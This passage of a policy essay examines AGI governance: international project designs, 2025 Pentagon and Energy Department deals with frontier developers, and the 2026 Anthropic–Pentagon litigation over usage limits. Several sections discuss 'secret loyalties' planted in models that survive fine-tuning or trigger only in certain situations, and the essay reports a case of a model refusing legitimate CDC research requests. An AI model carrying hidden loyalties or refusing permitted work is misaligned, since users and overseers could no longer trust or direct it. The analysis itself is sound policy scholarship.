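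The paper does not flatly contradict the 2024 note, because it considers only what would be desirable if the first project became a world government and does not claim that its proposals are best overall. If the leading developers stay within a few months of each other, competition can limit all of them, and Hadshar and Davidson's argument is fairly strong. If one developer gets far enough ahead, its rivals no longer matter much, and the more important question is who controls it.

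### One restricted body supplying many companies

Hadshar and Davidson also suggest a compromise in which one body would do all the pre-training and safety testing and have no other business. It would have to give several private companies access to models nearly as good as its best. The companies would fine-tune these models, which means training them further for particular uses, and compete to sell them.

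If only one body increased the scale of training, companies would no longer race to do so, but customers would still have a choice and the military could buy from several suppliers. This would require forbidding every other company from doing its own large training runs, so Congress would probably have to pass a law.

However, all those suppliers would sell versions of the same few models. A secret loyalty that survived fine-tuning would reach all of them, so the plan would lose much of the protection that independent developers offer. The body would also keep its best model to itself, and whoever controlled the body could threaten to withhold the next model from a company that refused a government request. The plan would therefore make AI more widely available but leave the most important decisions with one organisation.

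### An international project modelled on Intelsat

The philosopher Will MacAskill worked out a multilateral plan in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He modelled it on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. The project would give its members a monopoly on AGI for at least a short time, so they could slow development when necessary, but no single country would fully control it.

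The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would need the project's permission for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, ten times the threshold in California's law. Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders.

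The government would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would own the resulting models. A single project can therefore rely on contractors, as the Manhattan Project did, so contracting does not guarantee that several independent developers remain.

The United States would have 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent, and later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions include which company to hire, when to deploy a model, and rules that prevent the AI from being loyal to one person or country. They would need two-thirds of the votes and, in MacAskill's summary, the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States and all eight other founders together would have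 67 per cent of the votes, just above the threshold.

The United States might still be able to make major decisions alone. Companies can buy shares but get no votes, and unsold shares presumably carry none. The United States could therefore hold 52 of only 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, until other countries bought some of the 23 per cent. Only the rule about founding members would then prevent that, and the draft treaty leaves that rule out.

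The plan gives the United States a majority because MacAskill doubts it would join with less. Under the plan in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), other countries would influence a small number of decisions while the United States managed daily affairs. That makes the plan more realistic, but protection against an American president who wanted to misuse the project would come mostly from those few decisions, the divided weights and the switches. MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept the switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own.

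MacAskill tentatively considered this the best feasible plan, but he worried about bureaucracy and about concentrating more power than well-regulated private companies would have. He has since become more hesitant. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will have fairly modest effects, and that companies will, for ordinary commercial reasons, solve the problem of controlling AI.

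## 2025: the first Pentagon contracts with frontier developers and the Energy Department's partnerships

Hadshar and Davidson had suggested that the US government could get what it wanted from several AGI developers through defence contracts and public-private partnerships. In 2025 the government began to use both. The Pentagon hired four competing developers that summer, and the Energy Department offered companies scientific data, access to its laboratories and land for data centres.

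### Four agreements of the same size

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the armed forces, awarded agreements to OpenAI in June 2025 and to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's AI company xAI on 14 July. According to the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), the three July awards were fixed-amount prototype agreements, a type of other transaction agreement, worth $200 million each. The notice lists one under AIQ Phase LLC, apparently an xAI company.

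The $200 million was a ceiling, and the Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 to each company at signing, about 1 per cent of the ceiling. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an entry in a private database of procurement records, shows that OpenAI's total had hardly changed by the end of March 2026. An amendment had extended the work by a year, to June 2027, and added one dollar to the agreement's value. The database may miss classified spending or payments through other contracts, but the headlines about $200 million contracts clearly exaggerated what the Pentagon had promised to pay.

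HigherGov classifies the award as competed but does not give the number of bidders. Its *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* lists Anthropic's award the same way. A competed award lets the Pentagon follow a successful $2 million prototype with a far larger production contract without inviting new bids.

### What the companies agreed to do

The public could not read the agreements for more than a year. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that neither OpenAI nor the government would release the text of their contract. It then obtained more than 400 pages about all four companies through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and described them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

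The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The possible uses ranged from combat and automated decisions to logistics and intelligence. All four agreements also set up a two-way exchange of information:

| Subject | What the companies provide | What the Pentagon may provide |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Access to their best language models, and reports on how well they perform | Data for testing models on military tasks |
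| Plans | Projections of how frontier AI will develop, and comments on the Pentagon's AI strategy | Its plans and strategies for adopting AI |
| Threats | From Google, briefings on how adversaries use AI | Briefings on military missions and threats |
| Risks | Forecasts of the dangers of the next models | – |
| Staff | Engineers and policy experts for simulated crises | – |

The Pentagon chooses the military problems, and the companies work on them with its staff. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) noted that the Pentagon had not said publicly which missions it had in mind. The companies also have some influence over these choices because they advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy. General Groves had a similar problem with DuPont's advice in 1942. Having four advisers helps somewhat, since each can point out the weaknesses of the other three.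 But they all benefit if the Pentagon uses more AI, so it should not expect any of them to recommend using less.

The same difficulty is greater with the risk forecasts. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. In her view, their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favoured speculative dangers that suit their business. The Pentagon still has a good reason to ask the companies, because nobody else knows much about their unreleased models. The forecasts would be more useful if an independent team could test them against the models.

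A developer outside the information exchange would not know what the Pentagon planned to buy or which data it used to test models. The agreements therefore keep the four developers fairly equal while giving them all an advantage over newcomers.

The Pentagon blacked out many passages, citing military secrecy and commercial confidentiality, including descriptions of work it added to the agreements after the first versions. In a document of 27 February 2026 covering OpenAI's later deployment on classified networks, it blacked out an entire section called "System Oversight". The readable part of the document lets OpenAI place its engineers with combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or type of warfare. The released Google and xAI documents have no oversight section, but the Pentagon had not yet handed over those companies' equivalent classified-network agreements,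 which may contain oversight terms.

### Use restrictions and refusals

A developer can restrict what the military does with a model by writing the restriction into their agreement, either as a separate clause or by referring to the developer's published use policy. If the developer finds out that the military has broken the restriction, it can complain or perhaps stop supplying the model. The developer can also train the model to refuse certain requests, which works even when no one at the company can see what users are asking.

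An agreement's limits on use need not match what the model refuses to do. An agreement could forbid mass surveillance but also require a model that hardly ever refuses a request, and the ban would then depend almost entirely on the users' good behaviour. However, the military has legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals. For example, a bomb-disposal unit has little use for a model that won't discuss explosives.

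One of the released documents included a request for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the phrase appears in P00003, an updated version of the agreement. OpenAI and the Pentagon say this version was a draft. OpenAI says it rejected the wording and the Pentagon removed it before they signed.

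The evidence is mixed on whether the signed version included the clause. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer at first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A separate document shows that both sides agreed to a version of P00003 on 6 February 2026, but they could have removed the clause before then. Only the full signed text would settle the matter. If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, and a developer could still turn down the request.

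### Why the money gives the state little hold

OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue in 2025 at over $20 billion. The $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon contract was about 1 per cent of that, or 0.5 per cent a year if spent evenly over two years. The $2 million the Pentagon committed was about 0.01 per cent. Anthropic's annualised revenue was just over $5 billion in August 2025, so the full ceiling was nearly 4 per cent of it. For Google, the amount was negligible. None of these companies needed the money enough to have to change its policies to keep it.

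The companies also sold to other agencies for almost nothing. In September 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, announced that each agency could use xAI's Grok models for 42 cents, which it called the lowest price and longest term to date (GSA, 2025). In August, Anthropic had offered its Claude models to all three branches of government for a dollar (GSA, 2025). The companies presumably hoped for other benefits, such as paying customers later or the goodwill of officials.

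Some of the other benefits that the state can give or withhold are worth much more:

- Clearances. Staff need them to see classified data and to learn about threats from foreign spies. The executive decides who gets one, and since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) courts have rarely questioned its reasons.
- Reputation. A bank or a hospital may take a defence contract as evidence that a product is secure. Military work can also put off staff and customers, which may be one reason why OpenAI banned it until early 2024.
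- Energy and permits. Developers need huge amounts of electricity, and federal agencies control some of the land and approvals required for new data centres and power lines.
- Other agencies' business. If the Pentagon loses confidence in a company, other departments may follow, and so may private firms that work for them.

Such benefits could be worth far more than the payments. Suppose, for illustration, that a new data centre would bring a developer $5 billion in revenue a year. A six-month permit delay would cost it $2.5 billion in sales, more than twelve times the ceiling of a Pentagon agreement. The Intercept mentions no clause that makes permits depend on military work, but officials could delay a permit without writing the reason into a contract. A judge or a congressional committee would find this pressure much harder to detect than a cancelled payment.

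The state also has a hold over some developers through their owners and investors. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counted nine AI companies that had either received recent CDAO awards or owned a large share of a company that had. Together they had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Pentagon work in one fiscal year, over seven times the combined ceilings of the four agreements. A developer that could easily afford to lose its own agreement might therefore face pressure from an investor with much more to lose. Musk was in a similar position because of SpaceX's government contracts. But as Albon pointed out, President Trump threatened in June to cancel those contracts, and xAI still got a new one a month later.

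### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order starting the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. He compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but he did not create a state developer or merge private ones. He told the Energy Department to build a platform linking the supercomputers and data of its 17 national laboratories with AI models and automated experiments. The programme aims to double the productivity of American research and development within a decade, according to the Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612*, a template for the programme's research awards. A company or university with an award works towards agreed milestones, much as SpaceX did for NASA.

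In December the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including all four of the Pentagon's developers, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business. Many were memorandums of understanding, which usually state an intention to work together without requiring anyone to pay. Google offered scientists at every national laboratory early access to some of its research tools. Because the companies provide much of the value under agreements like these, officials cannot threaten to stop paying, but they can threaten to end a company's access to the laboratories.

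The department had three main ways of working with companies in 2025:

| Arrangement | What the state contributes | What the companies contribute | Who owns the results | Can rivals take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research | Data, scientists, laboratories | Models, engineers, computing power | Usually each side owns what its own staff invent | Yes, if they reach an agreement and meet security rules |
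| Shared supercomputers | Site, power, operating staff | Machines and capital | The two sides share the computing time | Only through the chosen hardware and cloud companies |
| Data centres on federal land | A lease | Building, equipment and money | The company owns the data centre | They can bid, but there are few sites |

Joint research often takes the form of a cooperative research and development agreement, which the order named as one option. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and buildings but cannot pay its partner, while the partner can also contribute money. The partner gets the chance to license inventions the laboratory makes during the project, and the government keeps a licence for its own use. The two sides can agree to keep new data confidential for up to five years.

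These rules are hard to apply when an AI system does much of the inventing. Suppose a developer's model, running at a national laboratory, proposes a new battery material, and the laboratory's robots make and test it. American patent law recognises only people as inventors, so ownership depends on whose staff contributed enough to count as inventors. If nobody did, there may be no patent, and the company with the best record of the experiment has an advantage. Trump's order told the department to write policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets that cover AI-directed experiments, so these questions were still open when the programme began.

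The right to train on the laboratories' data may affect competition between AGI developers more than patents do. A developer that could use decades of unpublished experiments to improve its general model would benefit long after the joint project ended. The order called for standard agreements and uniform security rules, so all companies face the same procedure, but they may still get different data. A small developer with no staff with security clearances, for example, would have little chance of seeing the restricted data. The department could reduce this inequality by offering the same data on the same terms to every qualified developer.

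The national laboratories were already using models from several companies. Livermore gave its staff access to Anthropic's Claude in 2025 and has also used OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT helped Livermore produce a preliminary model for fusion research in hours, work that might have taken months. OpenAI sells ChatGPT and the model was preliminary, so this is weak evidence of how much faster the whole research project became.

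In 2025, OpenAI also installed a model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, which put a frontier developer's model weights on a government machine. By contrast, an Anthropic official said in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, "We do not share our model weights." A laboratory can keep running a model on its own computer if relations with the developer break down, but it would still need permission to alter the model or use it for other purposes.

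The department relied on private capital for its new supercomputers. In October 2025 it announced a partnership worth about $1 billion with the chip maker AMD at Oak Ridge, and another with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. One of the planned machines at Argonne would have 100,000 Nvidia chips. The companies were to supply the machines and much of the money, the department was to provide the site, and both would use the computing power. This is quicker than waiting for Congress to pay for everything. But someone has to decide whose work comes first when both sides need a machine at once, and that decision could matter a great deal to a developer that rents time from one of the partners.

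### Data centres on federal land

The Energy Department also has land, often with strong power connections and fences left over from nuclear work. In April 2025 it identified 16 possible sites for AI data centres, and in July it chose four: Oak Ridge, Paducah, Savannah River and the Idaho National Laboratory. Union Carbide and DuPont had worked in government-owned nuclear plants at the first three. At the new data centres, the company would own the buildings and chips, and only the land would be government property.

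The department wanted the data centres running by the end of 2027. It was still inviting proposals in the autumn of 2025, so developers had only about two years to arrange finance, power and construction.

When the federal government leases land for data centres, it can set conditions that it might otherwise need a new law to impose. President Biden's January 2025 order on federal sites would have required tenants to supply clean power and meet security standards. President Trump revoked it in July and told agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. Either president could have used a lease to require safety tests of any model trained on the site. A company that disliked the terms could build on private land instead, though it might have to wait longer for electricity.

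How a lease affects the number of developers depends on the tenant. If a data-centre company leases the site and rents out its machines, several developers can use them. If a single developer leases the whole site, it gains computing power that its rivals may not be able to match for years. The department could require tenants to reserve some capacity for others, but that would make the lease less attractive to the largest bidders, who are the most likely to build quickly.

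### Speed against lock-in and thin oversight

The Pentagon justified its four agreements largely on the grounds of speed. CDAO (2025) described a "commercial-first approach" and cited the use of its own purchasing authority as proof that the department could keep up with new technology. The argument is fairly strong. OpenAI replaced its leading model within two months of signing, whereas a conventional military purchase can take years, so a slower process might have delivered an outdated model.

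Officials also pointed to the number of suppliers. Besides the four agreements, military staff could use models from various companies through the army's AI workspace and existing data platforms such as Maven Smart System. PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute* reported that the Pentagon made the same argument in May 2026, when it said that agreements with seven companies would prevent "AI vendor lock".

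Having four suppliers prevents lock-in only if they can replace one another. The companies' early plans overlapped but also differed, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*. OpenAI's included health care for service members and cyber defence. Google offered its own chips and computing systems cut off from outside networks, while Anthropic planned to adapt its models to the department's data. If each company becomes the only one that knows a particular military task, the Pentagon will depend on a single supplier for each of those tasks. To avoid this, it would have to give at least two companies the same task. That costs more at first and takes longer, which is presumably why a department in a hurry might not do it.

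The form of contract also drew criticism from an expert, who told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that other transaction agreements are a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals because they remove so many of the usual procedures. The 2025 awards do not look like a good example of favouritism, since every company received the same ceiling and first payment. But the identical amounts also suggest that CDAO did not try very hard to judge which proposals were worth more. A better test of fairness will come when it decides which prototypes to buy in large numbers.

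Critics worried more about testing. DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon whether it had checked the four models before making the awards. A defence official replied that the department would assess opportunities and risks during the work and was using "risk management practices", but declined to give details. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's earlier AI centre, thought the official should simply have said that the department would work with the companies on testing. He accepted experiments with untested models but wanted evidence of reliability before anyone used them in operations.

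Khlaaf thought even experiments were risky. If a company trains a model further on military data, an outsider may be able to extract some of that data by questioning the model. Someone might also have planted a behaviour in the model that appears only in certain situations, which is how a secret loyalty would work. She cited an incident from the week before the July awards, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler after xAI had changed its standing instructions. The incident shows how easily a developer can alter a model's behaviour for all its users at once. It is weaker evidence about secret loyalties, because the public noticed this change almost immediately.

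The Pentagon had also reduced its capacity to test that spring by cutting its independent weapons-testing office roughly in half. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, adds that because many AI systems are proprietary, it is doubtful that the department can get the data it needs to monitor them. It also says that Congress and the public often cannot see how the military uses these systems.

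The companies may not know how the military uses their models either. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the close cooperation in the documents casts doubt on the limits that developers claim to have set. Engineers who work beside military users could also help a company enforce its limits, because they have a better chance of noticing misuse, but the few with security clearances may be unable to tell their managers what they see. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

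## 2026: the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over terms of use

Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it relied on written terms to limit that use. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to drop those limits. The disagreement led to a ban on Anthropic's products in February 2026, and then to two federal rulings with opposite results. The fullest account of the facts is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She ruled for Anthropic, but neither side disputed most of the events she describes.

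### Two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave the public, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. Both limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them once a model was running on military systems.

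The dispute began when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and insisted on a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those on decisions to kill and surveillance of Americans. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough for decisions to kill. Its objection to surveillance was partly legal, because AI could expand surveillance of Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would rule out less than it seemed to. The reliability objection could disappear as models improve, but the legal one would probably last until Congress acted.

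On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted his policy. Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in democracies, and newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

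Two incidents added to officials' distrust. Michael later told the court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for permission to cross one of its red lines. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since it allowed for exceptions, but to an officer in the middle of an operation it would look like a veto. An Anthropic executive then questioned the use of Claude in a military operation in a conversation with another contractor. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The record does not show whether the executive objected on moral grounds or doubted that Claude could do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic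 did not object to this use of Claude.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other suppliers and would never let any of them veto its decisions. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets a department exclude a supplier's products from its contracts and its contractors' work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

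Amodei refused on 26 February. In a public statement, he accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he thought current technology could not safely handle some uses, and wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He had also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

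President Trump replied on social media the next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. In a post soon afterwards, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and told his department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He also forbade every company that did business with the military to do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred military contractors from using Claude even for unrelated work.

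The paperwork followed on Monday 2 March, when Michael wrote a four-page memorandum containing the government's entire justification. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Judge Lin dates this order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) dates it to 6 March.

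Many civilian agencies acted before the paperwork was complete. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the day of Trump's post. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with the company, and the agency in charge of the nuclear weapons laboratories issued stop-work orders. Judge Lin found no record that any agency had previously documented a supply-chain concern about Claude. Business with one department therefore gave a company little protection in a dispute with another, because all departments answered to the same president.

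### Two exclusion statutes

Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Congress wrote section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code because it worried that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that section 4713 of title 41 is newer and broader.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
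|---|---|---|
| Origin | Annual defence act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | Executive agencies |
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
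| Milder measures | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available | The same |
| Warning to the company | The statute does not require one in advance, though the Constitution may | Normally in advance, with a chance to respond |
| Court that heard Anthropic's case | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

Sections 3252 and 4713 would both clearly apply if a foreign intelligence service bribed an engineer to hide code that makes a model fail in wartime. If an American company instead openly trained its model to refuse to select human targets, and told the army so before signing a contract, section 3252 would seem not to apply, because the company is not an adversary in any ordinary sense. Section 4713 might still apply, because the company is a "person" and has deliberately stopped the model from doing something, but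 this depends on whether "manipulate" implies a bad motive.

Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic went further than either statute allows, and the government's lawyers later conceded that the ban had no statutory basis. According to Mondaq, even an exclusion under section 4713 covers only work on the government contract, so a defence contractor could still use Claude for unrelated business.

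### The California ruling

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the ban on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She held that section 3252 concerns covert attacks and hacking, and that a supplier does not become a potential enemy by openly and stubbornly insisting on its terms.

Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic gave uncontested evidence that it could do neither. A deployed model does not change by itself, Anthropic has no access to it, and any update is a new model that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before installing it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model. This is a reasonable worry, since testers cannot try every situation and a secret loyalty could be hidden in the ones they miss. But it applies to every developer, and the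 government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

That left only the government's distrust of Anthropic. Michael had written that the risk increased when the company insisted on its terms and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Pentagon regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael wrote the assessment instead and found Anthropic too risky, although he was also negotiating the contract and Anthropic had refused him.

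Section 3252 also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered. He sent six identical letters without discussing any. The most obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, which the Pentagon could do without designating Anthropic a security risk. The government replied that this would leave Claude in products from other contractors. That is probably its best argument for a formal exclusion, because the department might not know which of its software relies on Claude. But Michael had not raised the problem in his memorandum, and Judge Lin thought the Pentagon could probably deal with it under the ordinary rules on subcontractors.

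Judge Lin's free-speech ruling depended on the government's motive. Under the test for retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without them. Lin pointed out that Anthropic's usage restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance. The threat to designate the company came only after newspapers reported the dispute, and Hegseth attacked its "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. She concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic. At the hearing, she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

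Some of her evidence is weaker than she suggests. She thought it contradictory for the government to threaten to compel Anthropic's services and then, days later, call the company a danger. That is contradictory if the danger is sabotage, because an army would not force a suspected saboteur to supply it. But the two actions are consistent if the danger is that an important supplier will refuse. The government had difficulty using this explanation because section 3252 deals with sabotage.

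Judge Lin also held that, without an emergency, the government should have given Anthropic its reasons and let it respond before acting. She rejected the claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers or end its contracts lawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

In April the appeal court in Washington refused to suspend the exclusion under section 4713 while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference with military AI purchases in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They were openly divided at the May hearing. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical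 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson described the Pentagon's actions as "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026), *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*.

The court upheld the exclusion on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, based much of his opinion on how Anthropic trains Claude. The company admits it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. Katsas read this as a way to "manipulate" a product, because the word can simply mean to arrange or control. The result may deny the government a function it considers lawful and necessary. Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him.

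On this view, Anthropic's inability to reach a deployed model hardly matters, because it has already shaped the model's behaviour. The majority had fairly weak evidence that this threatened military work. It cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. The researchers were using the ordinary commercial model, not the national security version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority also relied on the episode with the executive. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises this evidence as Anthropic asserting that a potential operation would break its terms, a much stronger claim than the one Judge Lin found in her record.

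The reasoning also applies well beyond Anthropic, because frontier developers generally train their models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could probably apply the definition to any of its AI suppliers. It would still have to find a significant national security risk, but Steptoe reports that the court asked only whether the finding was reasonable and read ambiguities in the government's favour. Mondaq interprets the ruling as covering contractual restrictions as well. On that reading, a developer whose model never refused anything could still meet the definition if its contract forbade certain uses.

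The majority accepted Hegseth's finding that no milder measure was reasonably available. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the court quickly dismissed Anthropic's objections on this point. The judges also excused the department for not following the statute's procedure for advance warning. They thought a warning would not have changed Hegseth's decision, and noted that the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. Judge Lin had also considered Hegseth's stubbornness, but concluded that better information might still have changed his mind. The majority's reasoning awkwardly makes it easier to excuse an official for not hearing a company first when he is more determined to exclude it.

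On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's statements and that the company had suffered a penalty, but it did not find that the statements had caused the penalty. In its view, Hegseth excluded the company because it refused a contract term he considered essential, and he would have been entitled to do so whatever Anthropic said in public.

Judge Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she thought that section 4713 requires the same malicious intent as section 3252, and that the Pentagon had therefore used it unlawfully. The wording gives her some support, because "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" come first in the list, which suggests that "otherwise manipulate" means something similar. However, the list also includes "extract data", which people often do without malice.

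The two rulings can coexist as interpretations of different statutes. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusion that section 3252 requires a bad motive and that Anthropic did not have one. The courts also disagreed about speech, which the word "adversary" does not explain, since both applied the same First Amendment to largely the same events. They may have disagreed partly because they reviewed different measures. Judge Lin also had to consider Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on private business, and a dispute over military terms could not easily justify either. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from Pentagon work, which looks more like an ordinary, if harsh, response to a failed negotiation.

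### The position in late 2026

Anthropic's victory in California did not restore its Pentagon business, because the government needed only one valid statute to exclude it:

| Measure | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic | Blocked in California |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' private business with Anthropic | Blocked in California |
| Designation under section 3252 | Set aside |
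| Exclusion from Pentagon systems and contract work under section 4713 | In force |

Contractors still faced some uncertainty about the section 4713 exclusion. The National Law Review advised them to treat it as an active obligation. By 19 October, however, the Pentagon had not posted a formal order in the government's contractor database, which Steptoe considered necessary to apply the exclusion broadly. Without that order, much depended on what individual contracting officers asked for.

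On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). That claim is hard to accept because the majority's definition could cover so many suppliers.

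Full courts rarely agree to rehear cases, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thought this one had a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with California. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are fairly few to base a prediction on. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

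Meanwhile, other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April the company briefed officials on its newest model, Mythos, and White House staff met Amodei to discuss working together on it. Judge Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use Mythos. The rest of the department was removing Anthropic's older models at the time. The D.C. Circuit majority considered the continuing cooperation too limited to undermine Hegseth's finding, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer doubted that it was limited.

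### Should a supplier be able to set limits?

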